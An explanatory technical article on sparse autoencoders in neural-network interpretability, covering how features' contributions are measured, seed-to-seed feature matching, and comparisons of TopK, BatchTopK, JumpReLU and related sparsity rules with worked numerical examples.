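# How sparse autoencoder features share the work of reconstruction, and how dominant features are told apart from the long tail

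## How a sparse autoencoder divides an activation among features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model or an image model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called the dictionary. A direction and the rule that sets its weight together form a feature, also called a latent, atom or concept. Researchers use SAEs in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, because people can often describe a feature in words when they cannot describe the network's own parts.

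Features contribute very unequally. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 4,096 features on the image-text model SigLIP 2 and found that 512 of them account for about 99% of the total activation. Whether the other 3,500 or so matter depends partly on how researchers measure a feature's contribution. They use at least four measures, which can rank the same features differently.

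### Activation vectors and neurons

A neural network processes its input in layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token (a word or a piece of one), each patch of an image, or the input as a whole. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output) has 768 numbers per token. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a newer and larger model, it has 3,584. An activation vector can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction, in a space with one dimension per number.

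Such a list can't be fully interpreted one neuron (a unit whose output is a single number) at a time, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in the vision model Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

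One explanation is superposition. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic and Harvard, a network can store more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Properties that occur together then interfere with each other. If each property is rare, this seldom happens, and later nonlinear steps can filter out most of the interference.

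A neuron can also be unreadable without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a rotation is enough. Suppose two neurons store two properties in perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Then each neuron responds to both properties, even though two neurons have room to store them separately. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron in a model that must predict the next token. The input has one of four mutually exclusive properties, and each property determines a different next token. If the neuron fires for the first property only, the model can predict the token with certainty a quarter of the time and must guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for the first or the second, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7,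 so training will favour this ambiguous neuron.

In all these cases, the information may still lie along interpretable directions that don't align with any single neuron, and SAEs search for those directions. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a summary for general readers, reports splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A human evaluator who didn't know which were which rated the features as much more interpretable than the neurons.

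### The equations

Write $x$ for the activation vector. An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns $x$ into a list of coefficients $z$, one for each feature in the dictionary:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x - b) + b_{enc}\big)$$

The decoder turns the coefficients back into a vector, the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{enc}$ is a pattern, and the encoder computes a higher score the more closely the input matches it. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero, including all the negative ones. The result for feature $i$ is its coefficient $z_i$, and a feature with $z_i = 0$ is inactive on that input. The vector $d_i$ is the feature's direction, a column of the decoder. The decoder adds the same bias vector $b$ for every input, and $b_{enc}$ shifts the encoder's scores. A feature's encoder pattern and decoder direction are separate weights.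 *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) follows the common practice of starting each encoder as a copy of the decoder, but training then updates the two independently.

Every direction $d_i$ has length 1, and the measures below depend on this. Doubling a coefficient while halving the length of its direction leaves the output unchanged, so without a convention the size of a coefficient would be arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that the standard recipe removes this freedom by fixing the decoder vectors at unit length. A coefficient of 20 then means that the feature adds a vector of length 20 to the sum.

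Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the reconstruction error, $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, which is the squared length of the part of $x$ that the sum misses. The dictionary usually has many more features than $x$ has numbers. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a 512-neuron layer, and researchers at OpenAI have trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. With more unknown coefficients than numbers to match, infinitely many combinations would reproduce $x$. Requiring all but a few coefficients to be zero narrows the choice, and there are two main ways to impose this requirement.

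### A penalty on size or a limit on number

The older way adds a penalty to the training loss. The function $\sigma$ is then the plain ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The second term is the L1 penalty, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty pushes every coefficient down, and those that contribute little to the reconstruction end up at zero.

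The L1 penalty also shrinks the coefficients of features that should stay active. If an input has length $a$ and a single feature points exactly along it, training chooses the coefficient $z$ that minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is $a - \lambda/2$. With $a = 10$ and $\lambda = 2$, the coefficient is 9, although 10 would reconstruct the input perfectly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) set out to avoid this shrinkage in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. To measure it, they froze a trained decoder and the choice of active features, then re-optimised only the nonzero coefficients. The coefficients rose on average in SAEs with an L1 penalty, but not in SAEs with the alternative rule, TopK.

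TopK drops the L1 penalty and trains on reconstruction error alone. It limits the number of active features directly by keeping the $k$ largest encoder scores on each input and setting the rest to zero. At the same average number of active features, Gao and colleagues got better reconstructions from TopK than from ReLU with L1. But TopK gives every token exactly $k$ features, whether the token is a comma or the key word of a difficult sentence, which they call "likely suboptimal". A variant, BatchTopK, keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others.

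The choice between L1 and TopK affects the size of the coefficients as well as the quality of the fit. L1 penalizes large coefficients, while TopK only limits the number of active features to $k$. Under TopK, two features with huge coefficients whose contributions mostly cancel can therefore be as good a solution as one feature with a modest coefficient.

### Four measures of a feature's share

A feature's firing frequency is the fraction of inputs on which its coefficient is above zero. The firing frequencies of all the features in the dictionary sum to the average number of active features per input, written $L_0$. This limits how often a typical feature can fire. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses 16,384 features on GPT-2 with $k = 64$, so the average feature fires on about 0.4% of tokens.

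A feature's mean activation, $E[z_i]$, is its average coefficient over the whole dataset, zeros included. It equals the firing frequency times the average coefficient on the inputs where the feature is active, so unlike frequency alone, it also reflects how strongly the feature fires. The L1 penalty directly pushes down the sum of mean activations over the dictionary.

Squared energy, $E[z_i^2]$, is the feature's average squared coefficient. Since $d_i$ has unit length, this equals the average squared length of $z_i d_i$, the vector the feature adds to the reconstruction. Squaring matches the reconstruction error, which is a squared length too. It also gives rare, strong activations much more weight than a plain average would.

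These three measures need only the coefficients. The fourth, ablation importance, requires running the language model. Delisle and Tan replace the model's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, set one feature to zero everywhere, and record how much the model's cross-entropy (its average loss when predicting the next token) rises. They compare against the same model running on the intact reconstruction, so the measure excludes any damage done by the SAE as a whole. Two features with identical coefficients can differ widely in ablation importance, because later layers may depend heavily on one feature's direction and hardly at all on the other's. An image encoder such as SigLIP 2 has no next token to predict, so in this form the measure applies only to language models.

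Papadimitriou and colleagues call the average coefficient $E[z_i]$ a feature's "energy". Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, use the same word for the average square, $E[z_i^2]$. Both papers train SAEs on image-text models, including SigLIP 2, and share an author, Thomas Fel, so a reader could easily mistake one quantity for the other. In what follows, "mean activation" refers to $E[z_i]$ and "squared energy" to $E[z_i^2]$.

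Three invented features illustrate how far apart the two can be. Feature A fires on every input with coefficient 1, B fires on 1% of inputs with coefficient 20, and C fires on 10% with coefficient 3.

| Feature | Firing frequency | Coefficient when active | Mean activation | Share of total | Squared energy | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 1 | 1 | 67% | 1 | 17% |
| B | 1% | 20 | 0.2 | 13% | 4 | 68% |
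| C | 10% | 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 0.9 | 15% |

A dominates when the features are ranked by mean activation, and B comes last. Ranking them by squared energy makes B dominant, with almost exactly the share that A had before. For a feature that fires with a constant coefficient $c$, the squared energy is $c$ times the mean activation, so switching measures multiplies B's value by 20 and leaves A's unchanged.

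Both rankings are valid, but each has a weakness. Ranking by mean activation favours features that are steadily present, even when their importance is doubtful. In the extreme case, A has the same coefficient on every input, so it adds the same vector every time, which the bias $b$ could do just as well. Ranking by squared energy can favour features that are rarely active. B is inactive on 99 inputs out of 100, so someone who examines how the SAE handles a randomly chosen input will probably not see B at all.

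### Why the shares do not add up

The percentages in the table suggest a pie that the features divide among themselves. For mean activation there is a total, but it is a total of coefficients, and it isn't the size of any vector. Squared energy comes closer. Leave the bias aside and work out the average squared length of the reconstruction:

$$E\,\Big\|\sum_i z_i d_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_i E[z_i^2] + \sum_{i \neq j} E[z_i z_j]\, (d_i \cdot d_j)$$

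The first sum on the right is the total squared energy. The second has one cross term for every ordered pair of different features. Because the directions have unit length, $d_i \cdot d_j$ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions. A cross term is zero if the two features never fire together or if their directions are at right angles. Otherwise the pair's joint contribution is larger or smaller than the sum of their separate contributions.

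If two features are both active with coefficient 10 and their directions are nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.9, their squared energies are 100 each, or 200 together. The cross terms add 2 × 10 × 10 × (−0.9) = −180, so the sum of the two feature vectors has a squared length of 20, a tenth of the total squared energy, and a length of about 4.5. A single feature pointing in the direction of that sum, with a coefficient of about 4.5, would give the same reconstruction.

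An L1 penalty would strongly favor the solution whose coefficients sum to 4.5 over the one whose coefficients sum to 20. TopK would distinguish them only by the one extra place that the pair takes up among the $k$ active features. Delisle and Tan prove more generally that infinitely many TopK SAEs can perfectly reconstruct a signal that varies along a single direction. Two features can lean away from that direction on opposite sides so that their sideways parts cancel. The further they lean, the larger their coefficients have to be, without limit.

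Ablation has the same problem. Suppose the pair reconstructs its part of the input exactly. Removing both features gives a squared error of 20, the squared length of their combined output. Removing only one gives a squared error of 100, five times as much, because nothing now cancels the other feature's arrow of length 10. The sum of individual ablation effects can therefore be far larger than the effect of removing the group, and a feature can look important only because another feature offsets it.

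Delisle and Tan measured how much cross terms matter in trained SAEs, using groups of features whose directions lean unusually far toward the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most. They removed the PC1 component from each feature's contribution, then divided the sum of the squared lengths of what remained by the squared length of the total. Without cross terms, the ratio would be 1. It was 1.93 in Gemma-2-9B and 456.6 in Qwen-2.5-7B, with their other models in between. Random sets of features of the same size gave 0.89 to 0.99, so squared energies nearly add up for an arbitrary handful of features but can be far from doing so in particular groups.

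### Unexplained variance and dead features

All these shares are shares of the reconstruction, which misses part of the activation. The usual score for how much it misses is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{E\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{E\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always predicting the average. Explained variance is 1 − FVU, so an FVU of 0.05 means 95% explained. Gao and colleagues report the same ratio as "normalized MSE", but they first scale each activation vector to unit length. This makes their figures hard to compare with those from unscaled activations. Papadimitriou and colleagues report an R² score, which serves the same purpose as explained variance.

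FVU counts only departures from the average. Of the three invented features, A has the highest mean activation, but its activation is constant, so it accounts for none of the variance of the reconstruction. If the three directions are at right angles, B accounts for 83% of that variance and C for the other 17%.

A low FVU is only weak evidence that an SAE is good. FVU weights each direction by its variance, so it barely counts errors in low-variance directions, which the language model may depend on. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-feature SAE, its predictions became as bad as those of a model trained with 10% of the compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older scale, where 100% means no damage and 0% means as much damage as setting the activations to zero. They also point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature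 per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by storing a direction for each input, but we would learn nothing from it.

Some features contribute nothing because they have stopped firing. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if its coefficient has been zero for 10 million tokens. Under TopK, a feature whose score never makes the top $k$ always has a coefficient of zero, so the reconstruction error doesn't depend on its weights and training has no signal to improve it. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of a dictionary die. Bricken and colleagues had periodically reset dead units toward inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues instead start the encoder as a copy of the decoder and add a second loss that trains the dead features to predict the error left by the live ones. With both changes, only 7% of their 16 million features were dead.

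Dead features differ from the long tail, the many features that fire occasionally and add little. The boundary between the two groups depends partly on definitions, which vary. Gao and colleagues count a feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens as alive. In their default SAEs, Delisle and Tan count a feature as alive only if it fires on more than roughly one token in a thousand, which leaves 2,962 of 3,072 features in GPT-2 but only 5,098 of 14,336 in Qwen-2.5-7B. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as alive if its encoder pattern and decoder direction have a cosine above 0.1, regardless of how often it fires. A percentage "of alive features" can therefore have quite different denominators across papers.

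### Finding the same feature in another run

Training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. Training again with a different seed but the same data and settings produces an independent run with its own dictionary. Checking whether a feature reappears requires finding its counterpart in the new dictionary. Its position in the list does not help, because, as Paulo and Belrose observe, an SAE computes exactly the same function when its features are shuffled and renumbered.

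The standard way to compare features from two runs is by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. The Hungarian algorithm uses these similarities to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature in run 1 with the most similar feature in run 2, even if another feature has already been matched to it. The results differ when a run contains duplicates. If run 1 has two nearly identical features for the percent sign and run 2 has one, nearest-neighbour matching pairs both with that one, while the Hungarian algorithm has to pair one of them with an unrelated feature.

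In practice the difference has been small. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the sets of features matched by the two methods had an overlap of 0.978, where 1 would mean identical sets. When Delisle and Tan switched to one-to-one matching, the sharing rates of the 50 most important features in GPT-2 changed by less than 0.3 percentage points.

Both of those papers count a feature as shared with another run if its highest cosine with any feature in that run is at least 0.7, and the sharing rate is the fraction of features that pass. Paulo and Belrose use the same threshold in a stricter test, where matching by encoder patterns and matching by decoder directions must give the same partner, and both cosines must reach 0.7. The threshold is a convention, but a reasonable one. They found that the similarities of matched features form two humps, one for close counterparts and one for features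 that have little to do with their assigned partners. Chance matches are also very unlikely to pass, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Still, 0.7 is a looser standard than the word "shared" suggests. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and a feature that only just passes has more than half of its squared length outside its counterpart's direction.

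Some papers don't apply a threshold. The "stability" of Papadimitriou and colleagues is the average cosine over all Hungarian pairs, which is easy to mistake for a sharing rate. If half of a dictionary recurs perfectly and the other half has partners at right angles, the stability and the sharing rate are both 0.5. But if every feature has a partner at cosine 0.6 and the threshold is higher than that, the stability is 0.6 and the sharing rate is zero.

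*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* ignores the sign of the cosine, so a direction and its exact opposite count as a match. Delisle and Tan keep the sign, which seems better when coefficients can't be negative, since opposite directions then push the reconstruction opposite ways. Comparing more than two runs also requires deciding how often a feature must reappear to count as stable. Gerasimov and colleagues compare one run with 95 others and call a feature stable if it has a match in at least 95% of them and unstable if it has a match in at most 5%. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses only two other runs in its main experiments. It labels a feature stable if it has a match in both and unstable if it has a match in neither, and leaves the rest unlabeled.

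These comparisons of weights don't show whether two matched features also have the same effect on the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes that studies report both how many matched pairs reach a high cosine similarity and how many pass a test on the network's output. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of pairs that pass this test rises from layer 6 to layer 11, so a high cosine similarity may be a better guide to shared effects in some layers than in others.

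## How BatchTopK shares its budget on GPT-2 and Gemma 2

BatchTopK replaces TopK's fixed number of active features per token with one budget for the whole batch, and keeps the largest coefficients regardless of which tokens they occur on. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced this rule in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* as a small change to TopK. It improved reconstruction in their experiments, but it also makes features compete across tokens, so a feature whose coefficients are always small may never be selected.

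### The rule in training

Each training step processes a batch of $n$ activation vectors. The encoder scores every feature on every vector, which gives a table with $n$ rows and one column per feature. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores in each row. BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest scores in the whole table and sets the rest to zero. The decoder reconstructs each vector from the scores that remain in its row. A row keeps $k$ scores on average, but it can keep many more, or none. Bussmann and colleagues used batches of 4,096 tokens, so with $k = 32$ and a dictionary of 12,288 features, BatchTopK keeps 131,072 of about 50 million scores.

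A small example has two tokens, four features and $k = 2$. The features' directions are orthonormal (of length 1 and at right angles to each other), and each score equals the amount of its direction in the activation vector. Dropping a score of $z$ therefore adds $z^2$ to the squared error.

| | Scores | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 9, 7, 5, 1 | 9, 7 | 9, 7, 5 |
| Token 2 | 3, 2, 1, 0.5 | 3, 2 | 3 |
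| Total squared error | | 27.25 | 6.25 |

TopK has to drop the 5 from token 1 while it keeps the 2 in token 2. BatchTopK keeps the 5 and drops the 2 instead, which removes 25 from the total squared error and adds 4. No other choice of four scores gives a smaller total error here, because the error is the sum of the squares of the discarded scores. When feature directions overlap, this choice is no longer guaranteed to be the best, because the error also includes cross terms between features.

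BatchTopK lowers the total error, but token 2's error rises from 9% of its squared length to 37%, while token 1's falls from 17% to less than 1%. This is partly because token 1 has a longer activation vector. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024), which developed a nearly identical rule at the same time, scales every activation vector to length 1 before training. With that scaling, token 1's scores become 0.72, 0.56, 0.40 and 0.08, and token 2's become 0.79, 0.53, 0.26 and 0.13. Each token now has two of the four largest scores, so BatchTopK keeps the same features as TopK. After scaling, a token gets extra features only if its content is spread over many directions. A vector that lies along one direction has a single score of 1, whereas one spread evenly over nine directions has nine scores of about 0.33.

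The training loss has two terms:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2, \qquad e = x - \hat{x}$$

The second is the auxiliary loss for dead features, which BatchTopK takes unchanged from TopK. Here $e$ is the error that the active features leave, and $\hat{e}$ approximates that error using the highest-scoring dead features, usually 512 of them. The weight $\alpha$ is usually 1/32.

### One threshold at inference

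The batch rule is awkward once training is over, because the features that are active on a token depend on which other tokens happen to be in the batch. If token 2 had shared its batch with a weaker token, it might have kept its 2 as well. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the ranking with a fixed threshold:

$$\theta = E_X\big[\min\{z_{ij} \mid z_{ij} > 0\}\big]$$

They take the smallest surviving coefficient in each batch $X$ and average it over a number of batches. In the example, that coefficient is 3, so if it were 2 in a second batch, the threshold $\theta$ would be 2.5. From then on, the SAE treats each token separately and sets every score below $\theta$ to zero. Some later implementations track the threshold during training instead. Delisle and Tan, for example, use a running average that gives the old value a weight of 0.999 at each update.

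With a threshold, $k$ is no longer a strict limit. Text that produces larger scores than the training data activates more than $k$ features per token on average, and text that produces smaller scores activates fewer.

At inference, a BatchTopK SAE closely resembles a JumpReLU SAE, which also sets scores below a threshold to zero. But JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, and its training loss penalizes the number of active features. Researchers can choose that number directly with BatchTopK, while with JumpReLU they have to try several penalty strengths to get the number they want.

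### Results on the two models

Bussmann and colleagues trained each SAE on a billion tokens of web text, using activations from the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small or layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The dictionaries had 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 or 24,576 features on GPT-2 and 16,384 on Gemma, and $k$ was 16, 32 or 64. They measured the normalized reconstruction error and how much the language model's cross-entropy rose when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

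On GPT-2, BatchTopK beat TopK on both scores at nearly every dictionary size with $k = 32$, and at all three values of $k$ with 12,288 features. It also beat JumpReLU on both scores at every level of sparsity. On Gemma it again beat TopK, but the comparison with JumpReLU was mixed. BatchTopK reconstructed the activations better at all three values of $k$ and did less damage to the model's predictions at $k = 16$, but JumpReLU did less damage at 32 and 64. The part of the activations that BatchTopK fails to reconstruct at those two settings is small in squared length but seems to matter for Gemma's later layers.

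In these SAEs, some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80. The distribution has a peak at the low end, which comes from the special marker at the start of each sequence. Ayonrinde points out that the activation there is always the same, so it should be easy to reconstruct. The marker can't explain much of the improvement, though. In a sequence of the maximum length, 128 tokens, using one feature for the marker instead of 32 leaves 31 more for the other 127 tokens, or about a quarter of a feature each. Most of the gain presumably comes from differences among ordinary tokens.

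In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated how many dimensions the activations of two language models effectively occupy at each position in a text, and found that the number rose steadily with position. A late token may therefore need more features than an early one because it has more context behind it, but a fixed $k$ gives both the same number.

A later comparison did not reproduce BatchTopK's advantage over TopK. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, trained both kinds of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2 with the same four dictionary sizes and $k = 32$, and tested them on two collections of text. In seven of the eight comparisons, the two errors were within 0.005 of each other. In the eighth, BatchTopK's error was much higher, at 0.060 against TopK's 0.010. However, as the dictionary grows, TopK's error on web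 text goes from 0.014 to 0.059, then to 0.010 and then to 0.055. A larger dictionary should reconstruct at least as well as a smaller one, so some of the training runs probably went badly, and the result weakens the original finding only a little.

Bussmann and colleagues did not measure whether people can interpret the features, but they expected BatchTopK features to be about as interpretable as TopK features because the two designs are so similar. That is plausible, but the experiments show only that BatchTopK gives a better fit for a given number of active features.

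### Features with small coefficients

A common threshold applies the same cutoff to every feature, even though features differ in their usual range of coefficients. Suppose $\theta = 3$, and one feature usually has coefficients between 20 and 40 when the property it responds to is present. A coefficient of 4 on that feature is probably noise, but it passes. Another feature may range from 1 to 2.5 even on the inputs that match it best, so it never passes. If feature directions have length 1, this second feature could pass only if its coefficient were overstated, which would add error to the reconstruction.

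The threshold also affects the measures from the previous section. Every active coefficient is at least $\theta$, so if feature $i$ fires on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, then

$$E[z_i] \ge \theta\, p_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad E[z_i^2] \ge \theta^2 p_i$$

With $\theta = 3$, a feature whose mean activation is 0.003 can fire on at most one input in a thousand, so the long tail of a BatchTopK dictionary must consist of features that rarely fire. A property that is weakly present in most inputs either appears only on the inputs where it is strongest, and so looks rare, or doesn't appear at all. TopK has no such bound, because it keeps a coefficient of 0.1 if that coefficient is among the $k$ largest on its token.

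Whether this is a defect depends on whether small coefficients matter. BatchTopK and TopK both assume that larger activations contribute more to the reconstruction, which Ayonrinde calls the "Monotonic Importance Heuristic". JumpReLU relies on a weaker version because it compares a feature's coefficient only with that feature's own threshold, not with the coefficients of other features, which may have different natural scales. Ayonrinde acknowledges that some small activations may be critically important in a particular context, and that current SAEs have trouble capturing them.

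Some indirect evidence suggests that one threshold does not suit all features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with widely varying numbers of active features. They tested the SAEs with sparse probing, in which a simple classifier tries to detect a known property of the text from a few features, here 16. The two designs behaved similarly when few features were active per token, but JumpReLU did much better when many were.

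Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also measured how strongly typical inputs project onto the decoder directions. If a direction mixes several properties, most inputs should project onto it a little, which gives a wide hump around zero. At 750 active features the hump was narrower than at 200, a sign of cleaner features, but a second hump had appeared at large values. They suspect that at 750 the shared threshold was too low for some features and still too high for others, but they did not test this for individual features. This explanation would also fit Bussmann and colleagues' result on Gemma, where JumpReLU preserved the model's predictions better than BatchTopK at the two larger values of $k$.

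### The activation lottery

Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make a related objection in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*. They call BatchTopK's competition an "activation lottery", in which rare features with very large coefficients displace features that fire often at moderate strength and may be more informative. Their alternative, Sampled-SAE, first scores every feature by its activity across the batch and keeps only the top $K \times l$, where $K$ is, as usual, the average number of active features per token. It then sets all other features to zero and runs BatchTopK on the ones it kept. A small $l$ forces the tokens in a batch to share a few features, and a large $l$ brings the method closer to ordinary BatchTopK.

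They tried four ways of scoring features: the L2 norm of a feature's column in the table, the squared L2 norm, the entropy of the column, and a uniform score, which picks features at random. The first two give the same ranking, since squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order. It isn't clear that this ranking does what they want. They write that a feature with coefficient 10 on half the inputs scores higher than one with coefficient 100 on 5% of them. But the L2 norm ranks features by their mean squared coefficient over the batch, which is 0.5 × 100 = 50 for the steady feature and 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 for the rare one. The rare feature would score lower only if it fired on fewer than 0.5% of inputs.

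The entropy score has a similar problem. Its formula gives the highest values to features that fire evenly across the batch, but the accompanying explanation describes it as favoring selective features. The experiments still show the effect of restricting features to a pool, but they give weaker evidence about which features the pool should contain.

The main experiments used layer 6 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, with 65,536 features, $K = 60$ and values of $l$ from 1 to 100. The largest pool therefore held 6,000 features, about 9% of the dictionary. A pool of all 65,536 features would require an $l$ of about 1,092. Oozeer and colleagues found no single $l$ that was best on every measure.

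With L2 scoring and $l = 5$, the SAE left 4.7% of the variance unexplained, against 2.5% for BatchTopK. In return it did better on some of the sparse probing tests. The results cover four settings, apparently probes that could use 1, 2, 5 or 10 features:

| Features in the probe | Sampled-SAE (L2, $l = 5$) | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3% | 67.6% |
| 2 | 76.1% | 76.2% |
| 5 | 85.1% | 80.2% |
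| 10 | 85.6% | 87.6% |

Sampled-SAE with L2 scoring also reduced feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing on cases that a more specific feature covers. Less absorption would help a probe limited to one feature, because a general property is then less likely to be spread over several features. A probe that can use ten features can combine them to recover the property anyway, so BatchTopK's better reconstruction may matter more.

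Another reported gain is two to three times as many features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Much of this increase follows from the method's arithmetic. The batch rule fills $K$ places per token from a pool of $K \times l$ features, so if it fills them all, the average feature in the pool fires on $1/l$ of the tokens in the batch, or 20% for $l = 5$. At $l = 1$, there are exactly as many places as scores in the pool, so the batch rule keeps every score.

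BatchTopK scored better than Sampled-SAE on the other measures. Oozeer and colleagues had a language model describe each feature and then predict where it would fire. BatchTopK scored 0.887, and the versions of Sampled-SAE scored between 0.821 and 0.868. However, the test is not very strict about whether a feature has a single meaning. One BatchTopK feature with a perfect score had a description that combined legal terminology, prostaglandins and sociodemographic factors. BatchTopK features also had closer matches in runs from other seeds. Their average best cosine similarity was 0.277, compared with at most 0.179 for Sampled-SAE, although all of these values are low.

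None of this directly shows that a lottery takes place. Oozeer and colleagues designed a test with synthetic data, in which they knew the true features and could vary their frequency and strength. BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance in this data, but Sampled-SAE trained badly, and the researchers had not yet counted which kinds of features each method recovered. They also found no evidence that the more frequent features are more interpretable.

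Rare features also seem unlikely to take much of the budget from steady ones. Features compete for places on individual tokens, and a feature that fires on 5% of the tokens in a batch takes only 205 of the 245,760 places available at these settings, less than 0.1%. Steady features would lose a noticeable part of the budget only if a great many rare features were strong at once. Dropping the rare ones would then usually increase the reconstruction error, because their coefficients are larger. The objection therefore applies more to the choice of squared error as the goal than to how BatchTopK minimizes it.

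Giving every feature an equal share of the budget doesn't work well either. Ayonrinde tried a rule called Feature Choice, which makes each feature active on a set number of tokens in the batch. The SAE recovered over 10% less of the language model's loss when all features got the same number than when the numbers followed a Zipf distribution, the steeply falling curve that also describes word frequencies. Ayonrinde had found that the firing frequencies in the published SAEs of Gao and colleagues fit such a curve closely. For GPT-2, the frequency of the feature ranked $i$ is roughly proportional to $1/(i + 6.8)$, so the first feature fires about 130 times as often as the thousandth. Part of the inequality among features thus seems to reflect the activations themselves.

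### Choosing $k$

BatchTopK makes $k$ easy to set but doesn't provide a way to choose its value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that choosing $k$ by comparing reconstruction errors can be misleading. They built artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. A BatchTopK SAE trained with $k = 11$ learned the true features. One trained with $k = 5$ mixed correlated features together and had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE with the 50 correct directions and the same limit of 5 had an error of 4.88. When $k$ is too small, training on reconstruction therefore leads away from the correct features, because one mixed direction can stand in for several features that tend to occur together.

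The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for the $k$ at which the decoder directions overlap least. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B this was around 200, and sparse probing performance was also near its best there. Bussmann and colleagues had tested the same layer with $k$ no higher than 64. If the estimate is right, all of their Gemma SAEs probably contain mixed features, and the strongest features in such an SAE may be strong partly because of the mixing. The method is better at ruling out values that are much too small than at finding an exact optimum, because the overlap can be almost constant over a wide range of $k$.

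Wang and colleagues let the SAE determine the number of active features for each input. They use sparsemax, a function that subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from all the scores on an input, sets negative results to zero, and chooses $\tau$ so that the remaining coefficients sum to 1. Scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 give $\tau = 0.3$ and two active features, with coefficients 0.6 and 0.4. If the first score is 2.0 instead, $\tau$ is 1 and only one feature is active. Four features with equal scores of 0.5 would all be active, each with a coefficient of 0.25. The number of active features depends on how far the highest scores exceed the others on that input, and not on other inputs in the batch.

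They trained this SAE on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using ImageNet photographs. It used 24 features per input on average. They then retrained TopK and BatchTopK with $k = 24$ instead of 32. They tested how well CLIP could still classify photographs of food from the reconstructions, and in some tests they kept only the features that fire most often for each class.

| Features kept | TopK, $k = 32$ | TopK, $k = 24$ | BatchTopK, $k = 32$ | BatchTopK, $k = 24$ |
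|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6% | 1.0% | 6.5% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 21.7% | 24.4% | 37.9% | 44.5% |
| 10 | 30.2% | 42.9% | 49.0% | 49.5% |
| 50 | 57.9% | 66.8% | 68.4% | 69.4% |
| All 49,152 | 55.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% | 75.6% |

BatchTopK improved in every row, though mostly by about a point or less, while TopK got worse in two of the five. This modestly supports 24 over 32 on one set of images, but doesn't show that 24 is the best value. The table also suggests that useful information can be concentrated in relatively few features, since the 50 most frequent features per class in the BatchTopK SAE with $k = 32$ get within about seven points of the full dictionary.

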